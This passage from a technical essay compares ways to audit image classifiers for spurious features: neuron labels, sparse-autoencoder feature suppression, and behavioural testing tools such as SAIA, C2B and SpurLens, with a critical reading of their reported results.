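The same paper compares the weight edit with neuron pruning more directly, on networks with a planted trigger, a small pattern that makes the network predict a class the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs, the trigger originally worked 99.9% of the time. Pruning neurons with the help of 20 cleaned images reduced this to 12.2% but lowered overall accuracy by 4.0 points. The weight edit reduced it to 0.3% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. So pruning can remove most of a dependence in some cases, though a planted trigger may involve fewer neurons than reddened skin does.

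An auditor could use neuron labels to find the patches and then this method to remove the dependence. The method requires a convincing cleaned copy of the image, which is easy to make for a plaster on plain skin but hard for skin that is red all over.

### Suppressing sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers often propose sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations x into separate features, as a remedy for mixed neurons:

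x = Σ_j f_j · n_j + b + ε

where n_j is the fixed direction of feature j, f_j is how active the feature is, b is a constant and ε is the part that the features fail to reproduce. Setting f_j to zero removes one feature from the sum while leaving the others alone, even if they involve the same neurons.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried this on a version of CLIP. They used CLIP as a classifier by comparing each picture with phrases that name the classes. At each layer, the network represents each part of the picture with 768 numbers, which the autoencoders turned into 49,152 features.

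The researchers did not use feature labels to decide which features to suppress. For each dataset, they divided the training images by a known annotation, such as water or land background, and chose every feature whose average activation was higher by at least τ on one side:

mean of f_j with the attribute > mean of f_j without it + τ

They chose τ on a validation set with known groups. Under a strict rule, τ had to improve both overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed rule, the other groups could lose up to 4% in accuracy. As controls, they applied the same procedure to the network's original 768 numbers and also suppressed random features.

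Besides Waterbirds, the experiments used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The task was to classify gender, and blond hair was the spurious feature. The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy over all layers and autoencoders.

| Dataset and rule | No edit | Original numbers | Random features | Chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8% | 78.9% | 77.8% | 81.1% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8% | 80.6% | 78.9% | 86.7% |
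| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 36.6% |

Using the test images to pick the best of many runs inflates the results, but the random features, selected the same way, gained at most 1.1 points, so most of the improvement is real. Some of the gains amount to a small number of images. The CelebA accuracies differ by multiples of 0.56 points, which suggests a group of 180 images, so the strict gain would be six images and the relaxed gain 16.

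The edit worked much less well on Waterbirds. Even under the relaxed rule, CLIP misclassified 63% of the worst group. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a background is spread over the whole picture and mixes with other features as it passes through the layers, whereas hair colour is confined to one place. The edits worked best at earlier layers for Waterbirds than for CelebA, which fits this explanation, but two datasets are not much evidence.

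The remainder ε may also preserve part of the dependence. For one type of autoencoder, the features reproduced 68% to 83% of the variation in the activations, depending on the layer. Adding the remainder back after an edit keeps any background information in it, but leaving it out may remove information that the classifier needs.

The third test was about misleading text, such as the word "tiger" written across a picture of something else. The researchers needed no existing annotations, because they could add text to ordinary pictures and choose the features that became more active. They then also chose every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 to one already chosen. Random directions in a 768-dimensional space have similarities of around ±0.036, so 0.2 is far above chance. This step directly addresses the problem of backup neurons, because it finds features similar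 to those the auditor already has.

The final list contained 495 features, about 1% of the total. The table shows accuracy on three sets of pictures with misleading text. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that adds a learned word before the class name and leaves the image part of CLIP unchanged.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
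| Chosen features suppressed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppressing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by only 0.7 points. The gain of 25 points on the third set shows that feature edits can remove a large dependence, at least when the auditor knows what the classifier depends on and can add it to pictures at will. The same procedure would suit the skin-cancer classifier, because Dreyer and colleagues already had pairs of images with and without each artefact.

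None of these experiments tests whether labels for sparse-autoencoder features are good enough to guide a repair. An auditor with background annotations for Waterbirds could also refit the final layer on balanced images. Le and colleagues raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6% this way, although their network was trained on Waterbirds and CLIP was not.

### When Waterbirds has nothing to remove

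An edit can only remove a dependence that the classifier has. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to test sparse autoencoders for three image networks, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, on Waterbirds. They dropped the test because the networks did not seem to pick up the correlation between birds and backgrounds.

Their planned score compares three simple classifiers on top of a network's activations or features:

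score = (acc_edited − acc_biased) / (acc_balanced − acc_biased)

Here acc_biased is the accuracy after training on the correlated images, acc_balanced after training on balanced ones, and acc_edited after removing the suspect features. Suppose the biased classifier gets 95.0% and the balanced one 95.4%. An edit that happens to add 0.2 points scores 50%, although 0.2 points is only about 12 of the 5,794 test images. If the biased and balanced classifiers have equal accuracy, the score is undefined.

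Dhimoila and colleagues give no accuracies and no explanation. CLIP's 22.4% is a reason for caution about concluding that newer networks avoid the problem, since SigLIP is also trained to match pictures with text. The results may differ because Dhimoila and colleagues trained a classifier on bird images, whereas Joseph and colleagues relied on CLIP's associations with the words for the two classes, and CLIP may match "waterbird" with pictures of water. Anyone who tests a repair on Waterbirds should therefore report worst-group accuracy both before and after the edit.

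### Are single neurons clean enough?

The case for sparse autoencoders depends on how badly neurons mix unrelated things. In the images Joseph and colleagues show, the autoencoders' features look much cleaner than what they call neurons. They also found that turning up individual features in a late layer could steer CLIP towards about 550 of 5,000 concepts, compared with about 50 for neurons. However, there are 64 times as many features as neurons, so the average neuron reached more concepts than the average feature.

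The study's comparison may also underestimate neurons. The 768 numbers come from the network's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. There is no particular reason to expect a single position in this total to have one meaning. A neuron inside a layer is a better candidate for having one meaning because it stays inactive until a particular pattern appears, but the study did not ablate such neurons.

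Two publications argue that such neurons are cleaner than most researchers had assumed. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

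Cammarata's estimate is for a language model, so it may not carry over to image classifiers. If a neuron does one job with positive activations and another with negative ones, setting its activation to zero removes both. An auditor who wants to remove only one job would have to block only activations of that sign. Most neurons in a ResNet can't have negative activations, so their jobs can't be separated this way.

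Anthropic's result doesn't rule out a neuron that responds to dogs in some pictures and cupcakes in others. Deleting such a neuron removes its response to both, even though it never responds to both at once. If 90% of the skin-cancer classifier's 512 neurons each responded to a single feature, about 51 would still respond to several, which is more than the 40 that Dreyer and colleagues deleted.

Dreyer and colleagues found that neurons in ResNets had clearer exemplars than those in vision transformers. Small networks such as ResNet18 had more polysemantic neurons than large ones, probably because they have to fit more features into fewer neurons. Longer training also made neurons clearer. I would therefore start with neurons when auditing a large convolutional classifier, and with sparse-autoencoder features when auditing a vision transformer.

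Cleaner neurons would make labels more accurate and deletions less harmful, but they would not remove the backups. The most useful experiment would be to repair two copies of the same classifier, one by deleting neurons and the other by suppressing sparse-autoencoder features, selecting the neurons and features by their labels alone. The skin-cancer classifier would suit this experiment because its pruned and retrained versions already provide a lower and an upper benchmark.

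## Comparing neuron labels with behavioural testing

Behavioural testing can find a dependence on plasters or reddened skin however many neurons are involved, but a person or program must first propose the feature and supply images with and without it. A label-based audit can find the dependence only if a neuron responds to the feature strongly enough for it to appear in the exemplars, and the label mentions it.

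### A feature that each approach would miss

Suppose most of the landbird photographs used to train a bird classifier came from a website that prints a small logo in the corner, and one neuron learned to respond to the logo. Its exemplars would show different birds in different places, all with the logo, so labelling software with "logo" in its vocabulary would probably choose that label. A behavioural tester who had listed water, trees, sky, snow and people as possible spurious features would vary each of these but not the logo, and would pass the classifier.

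Suppose instead that the landbird photographs are brighter than the waterbird photographs. Halving a picture's brightness lowers the lead of "landbird" by 0.01 through each of 400 neurons, so a landbird with a lead of 3 ends up 1 point behind (3 − 400 × 0.01 = −1). No label would mention brightness, because each neuron's exemplars depend mainly on something else, such as feathers or beaks. But a tester who ran the common check of darkening the test images would see the accuracy on landbirds collapse.

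Behavioural testing and neuron labels fail for different reasons, so using both should catch more spurious features than using either alone. As an invented example, suppose a tester thinks of half of all spurious features, finds suitable images for 80% of those, and gets a clear result for 90% of the features with suitable images. Behavioural testing then catches 36% of the features (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). Suppose also that 70% of the features have their own neuron, 60% of those neurons are labelled correctly, and the auditor recognises 90% of the correct labels as suspicious. A label-based audit then catches about 38% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9). Together they would catch about 60% if their failures were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, because a feature that is hard to put into words is harder for software to label and less likely to occur to a tester.

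### SAIA, an agent that tests its own conclusions

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* introduces SAIA, an agent that automates the reasoning a behavioural tester would do. Its tools are similar to MAIA's, but it applies them to a class score instead of a neuron.

1. Look at the real images with the highest scores for a class, such as "suit", and write hypotheses about what raises the score.
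2. Generate or edit pictures to test the hypotheses, and measure the score of each picture.
3. State a conclusion, such as "the classifier prefers suits in corporate settings".
4. Have a separate language model write ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for pictures that should score low. All 20 pictures should contain a suit.
5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, look for what the high-scoring pictures really have in common and start again, for up to ten rounds.

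In the suit example, some pictures without a corporate setting scored high and some with one scored low. SAIA tried again and concluded that the classifier scored suits higher when men wore them. This time, the pictures that should score high got 0.65 to 0.75, and the others got 0.17 to 0.27.

The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted dependences of 18 kinds: two genders, two age groups, five colours, two materials, six settings and the state of the object, such as a vase with flowers in it. Each model combines an existing object detector with a second network that checks for the planted attribute. If the detector gives a bird a score of s, a model that depends on beaches returns

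s, if the bird is on a beach
(1 − α) · s, if the bird is somewhere else
a random number between 0 and 0.1, if there is no bird

The wording of *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* is ambiguous about whether the multiplier is α or 1 − α, but its poster gives 1 − α. A bird with s = 0.8 then scores 0.40 away from the beach when α is 0.5, and 0.08 when α is 0.9. At the stronger setting, the model scores a bird in a forest much as it would an image with no bird, which is an unusually obvious fault.

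The researchers compared SAIA with three baselines. A MILAN-style method described the highest-scoring images and ran no experiments. A MAIA-style agent ran experiments with the same tools and language model as SAIA but never checked its conclusion. The third baseline ran ten such agents and kept the best answer.

One measure was predictiveness, the share of 20 new generated pictures for which a description correctly predicted a high or low score. SAIA's descriptions were more predictive than those from all three baselines at both settings of α, and they improved over the rounds. The measure favours SAIA somewhat, because SAIA revises its answer until it passes almost the same test. But the baseline with ten agents also chose its answer by predictiveness and still did worse, so SAIA's advantage isn't only due to having more attempts.

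The other measure does not have this problem. GPT-4 saw the true description of the planted dependence and chose whether SAIA's description or a baseline's was closer to it in meaning. At α = 0.9 it chose SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the baseline, where 50% would mean no preference. This advantage is small, since we would expect a rate of 60% if SAIA's description were clearly better for a fifth of the models and GPT-4 chose at random for the rest. The rate varied little between the three baselines, so by this measure describing the top images worked about as well as running experiments without checking the conclusion.

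### Two planted features at once

SAIA's advantage was larger for ten extra models with two planted features each. Five gave a high score only when both features were present, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, while the other five did so when at least one was present.

| Models and agent | Neither found | One found | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features needed, MAIA-style | 20% | 80% | 0% |
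| Both features needed, SAIA | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Either feature enough, MAIA-style | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Either feature enough, SAIA | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Each percentage is out of five models, so the 20% in the bottom row is a single model. SAIA had all four successes in the "both needed" group. If the agents were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 42 times, so the difference is probably real.

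When either of two features is enough for a high score, changing one at a time reveals little. For example, if a model gives a high score to any bench that is wooden or on a beach, a wooden bench on a beach still scores high after it is moved to a park or replaced with a metal one. SAIA concluded that one such model gave higher scores to traditional park benches in natural settings, probably because these benches are often made of wood. The researchers suggest that SAIA also tends to stop once it has found one of the features.

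Neuron labels should have an advantage in this case. If a trained network had one neuron for wood and another for beaches, each would have its own exemplars and label, whether or not the other could produce the same prediction. The auditor would only have to remember to ablate the two together.

### What SAIA's results say about neuron labels

These experiments can't show whether neuron labels or behavioural tests are better. The planted dependence is in the rule that combines two networks, so no hidden neuron has learned it and a label-based audit could not find it. The MILAN-style baseline describes images that maximise the model's output, so it is also a simple behavioural method. A fair comparison would require training the dependences into ordinary classifiers, then giving one group of auditors the neuron labels and another group only the outputs.

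The planted features are also easy to name and draw, and none is a watermark, a blur or a tint. SAIA's instructions give two example findings, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on beaches. White objects and beach settings are both among the 18 kinds of planted dependence.

SAIA did less well when the researchers reversed familiar associations, for example with a tie detector that responded more strongly to ties on women. The researchers suggest that the language model's learned associations limit which hypotheses it proposes. The image generator adds to the problem because it almost always draws a man when the prompt asks for "a person wearing a tie". If every test picture shows a man, an agent can't detect that the wearer's gender matters. When the researchers varied how often the generator drew men, SAIA always found the bias in a tie detector that responded more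 strongly to ties on men, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men.

Effects measured on generated pictures may also be the wrong size. The researchers used real photographs to check several dependences that SAIA had reported in CLIP and in YOLOv8, an object detector. CLIP's average score for "wine glass" was 0.06 higher with the reported feature on generated pictures but only 0.01 higher on real ones. YOLOv8 detects bikers best from behind or at an angle, and the difference was 0.03 on generated pictures but 0.15 on real ones. For all five concepts checked, the effect had the same direction on both kinds of picture. Neither set of figures is clearly right, because real photographs can also differ in other ways. For instance, bikers seen from the front may tend to be further away.

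### Language models that write the list of suspects

Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA on class scores before SAIA existed. They gave it a class name and asked it to find pictures of that class to which a ResNet-152 gave low scores. According to MIT CSAIL, MAIA found that the classifier was likely to mislabel black labradors, which suggests a preference for yellow ones. Fur colour is part of the dog, so this is uneven accuracy within a class rather than dependence on the background. The evidence consists of examples like this one, with no estimate of how many biases MAIA missed.

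Guimard, D’Incà and colleagues, in *Classifier-to-Bias* (2025), measured how often such a search succeeds. Their method, C2B, needs only a description of the task and the list of classes. A language model proposes attributes for each class, such as lighting for "minibus", and possible values, such as daytime and night-time. It then writes a caption for each value, and a search retrieves 20 matching images, either from the web or from CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned pictures. The bias score of value v is

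bias(v) = accuracy on images with v − average accuracy on images with the other values

A ResNet50 classified minibuses more accurately in daytime images than in night-time ones. To test how many known biases C2B would find, Guimard and colleagues used two datasets with human-annotated image attributes. They counted an attribute as a true bias if it changed accuracy on a class by more than five points.

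| Classifier and image source | Found | Found with the wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face attributes, web search | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| Face attributes, CC12M | 10.8% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet ResNet50, web search | 7.8% | 8.5% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet ResNet50, CC12M | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |

The high share of misses is partly due to the scoring, which counted a match only if C2B's wording was very close to the annotation's. The wrong directions are more worrying, because when C2B did find an annotated bias in the ImageNet classifier, it was no better than chance at identifying whether the attribute helped or hurt.

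The small number of images probably contributes to this. With 20 images per value, a single image changes accuracy by five percentage points, which is the threshold for a bias. If a classifier is right 80% of the time whatever the lighting, two independent sets of 20 images will still differ by at least five points about 84% of the time. The retrieved images may also not match their captions. When the researchers used CLIP to search a set of faces for combinations of attributes, only slightly more than 40% of even the top-ranked results were correct. If some of the "night-time minibus" images show no minibus, the classifier will seem less accurate at night than it is.

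C2B still found more of the annotated biases than Bias-to-Text, an earlier method that looks for keywords in captions of misclassified images. Bias-to-Text found 4.5% of the biases for the face classifier and 2.4% for the ResNet50, even though it used labelled images.

### SpurLens and a comparison with neurons

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, use many more images per feature. They test language models that accept images, not ordinary classifiers, but the same procedure would work for both. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with a class, and further questions to GPT-4 filter out unsuitable ones. An object detector then ranks a large set of real photographs of the class by how confidently it detects each cue. For every cue, the researchers compare the 50 or 100 photographs at the top of the ranking with the same number at the bottom:

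gap = accuracy at the top − accuracy at the bottom

For each class, they report the cue with the largest gap between recognition with and without it. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of the objects with the cue present and 67.6% without it. The same method can find false positives using photographs that do not contain the object. For example, LLaVA often reported a bird in photographs that showed a bird feeder but no bird.

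The detector seems good enough for this purpose. In 93% of the COCO images they checked, people agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present. Gaps based on their annotations had a correlation of 0.988 with the original gaps.

The list of cues is a bigger limitation. The filters remove anything without a clear outline, such as sunlight, so they would also remove a blur or a tint. For "howler monkey", GPT-4o suggested leaves, vines, bananas and 25 other things from nature. It did not suggest a cage, a fence or a person, although photographs from zoos could easily contain all three. Asking another language model may not help much. Lists from Gemini and Qwen for the same class also lacked these cues, and across all the classes, 42% to 52% of their suggestions were nearly the same as one of GPT-4's. Hosseini and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that the results do not depend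 on the choice of language model, but it also means that the models probably overlook many of the same cues.

One of their checks compares SpurLens almost directly with neurons. It uses 15 ImageNet classes whose images earlier researchers had ranked by the activations of neurons from Salient ImageNet, the collection in which people judged neurons as core or spurious. The table shows the gaps from this neuron ranking and from SpurLens on the same images. The last column gives the largest gap among 16 random rankings.

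| Model | SpurLens cue | Neuron ranking | Best of 16 random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 6.3 | 9.1 |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that SpurLens is more effective than the earlier method. But SpurLens's result is the best of up to 32 attempts per class, whereas the neuron ranking had only one. A single useless ranking would have an average gap of zero, so the random column is the wrong comparison for the neurons. If the random gaps are roughly normal, the best of 16 is about 1.77 standard deviations above zero. For GPT-4o-mini, this implies a standard deviation of about 5.1 points for one ranking of one class, and about 1.3 points for an average over 15 classes. The neuron ranking's gap of 6.3 points is almost five times the latter, so the ranking did reflect something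 that affects the model.

The random column is also a slightly low baseline for SpurLens. The best of 32 random rankings would be about 17% higher than the best of 16. For Qwen2-VL that would be 6.2, which is more than SpurLens achieved. The filters removed some of the 32 cues, so the right baseline is between the two. For LLaVA, SpurLens is well above chance even against the higher baseline. The researchers could make the comparison fair by choosing the cue on half of the images and measuring its gap on the other half.

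The neurons also came from a different network than the ones under test, so they could reveal only spurious features that this network shared with the tested ones. They covered few features per class, and the earlier work had found no spurious neurons for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's classes. However, people had inspected these neurons by hand, so the comparison does not show how well automatic labels would have done.

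### When the auditor does not know what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods on classifiers trained to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds. For each faulty classifier, they planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images and associated it with a single class.

They confirmed the fault by adding the feature to images that the classifier had not assigned to class j, and measuring how many moved there:

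spurious score = P(prediction is j with the feature added | prediction was not j without it)

A classifier counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and every planted feature. This is itself a very effective behavioural test. Anyone who suspects the tag can paste it onto some X-rays and get a clear answer without an explanation method.

The heatmaps distinguished less clearly between faulty classifiers and sound ones, which ignored the tag. For images with the tag, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images. On the dog-breed task, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty classifiers and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones, depending on the heatmap method. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore poor evidence that the classifier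 uses it.

The researchers also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants knew in advance which spurious features might be present. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). TCAV, one of the methods in the study, measures how much a class depends on a concept the user defines. The table gives the median ratings.

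| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Without a warning, no method brought the median rating below 3. People who saw heatmaps or TCAV results without a warning still rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the sound one, so the explanations were of some use. But a one-point difference may not mean much, because people who got a warning and saw only predictions rated the faulty classifier one point higher than the sound one, with no good reason to prefer it.

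The results carry over only partly to neuron labels. In the hardest condition for the heatmaps, the user had only images without the planted feature. A heatmap explains one image at a time, so it can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Labelling software would find the tagged X-rays if its image set included them, but an auditor who used untagged X-rays from another hospital would have the same problem as the heatmap users.

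False alarms should also occur here, because a neuron that detects letters would look just as suspicious in a working network as in a faulty one. In this case, though, the auditor can check by ablating the neuron.

The user study also suggests that a label search can fail at its last step, when a person has to notice the problem. Someone who reads "white letters" in a list of 2,048 labels may not suspect a problem, especially if most of the other labels describe bones and joints. A similar study with neuron labels would show how often people notice, and how much a warning helps.

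### Which approach to use at each step

Rott Shaham and colleagues describe existing labelling methods as useful almost only for generating hypotheses. Behavioural testing is weakest at that step, so a sensible audit would alternate between labelling and behavioural testing.

| Step | Approach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check familiar suspects, such as backgrounds, lighting and people | Behavioural testing | A few hundred images per class |
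| Look for features that nobody suspected | Neuron labels, with exemplars from the training images | One labelling run, then inspection by hand |
| Confirm each feature found | Behavioural testing with the feature added and removed | Images made for that feature |
| Decide what to edit | Neuron labels and ablation | One run over the test images for each neuron or group |
| Test the repaired classifier | Behavioural testing on a conflict set | New images that played no part in the repair |

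An audit should start with features already suspected of being spurious, because they are easy to test. C2B tried 21 values for "minibus", for a total of 420 images. At that rate, 1,000 classes would need 420,000 images, about a third as many as ImageNet's training set. An ordinary classifier can process that many quickly, and more images per value would make the results more reliable. Checking that the images show what they should takes the most effort.

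An agent such as SAIA costs more per class. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics card. Most runs end after two to four rounds, so auditing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would take two to eight weeks on one card and cost at most $3,000. It makes more sense there to use the agent only on classes that already look suspicious. For a medical classifier with two classes, an auditor could afford to run SAIA many times with different starting hypotheses.

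With neuron labels, one labelling run covers every class. Under the error rates assumed earlier, a search of 2,048 labels would return about 125 neurons to inspect. At two minutes each, inspecting them would take about four hours, whether the classifier has two classes or 1,000. But to label the neurons, the auditor needs the network's weights and preferably its training images. If a company offers a classifier only as an online service, the auditor has to use behavioural testing.

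An auditor with access to the weights could combine the approaches more closely by giving an agent like SAIA the labels of the neurons most relevant to a class as its first hypotheses. A label such as "logo" might prompt a test that a language model would not have proposed by itself. If the label were wrong, the generated pictures would probably not change the class score, and the agent would move on to the next label. The labels would still miss a brightness effect spread over 400 neurons, so the agent should reserve some rounds for its own hypotheses.
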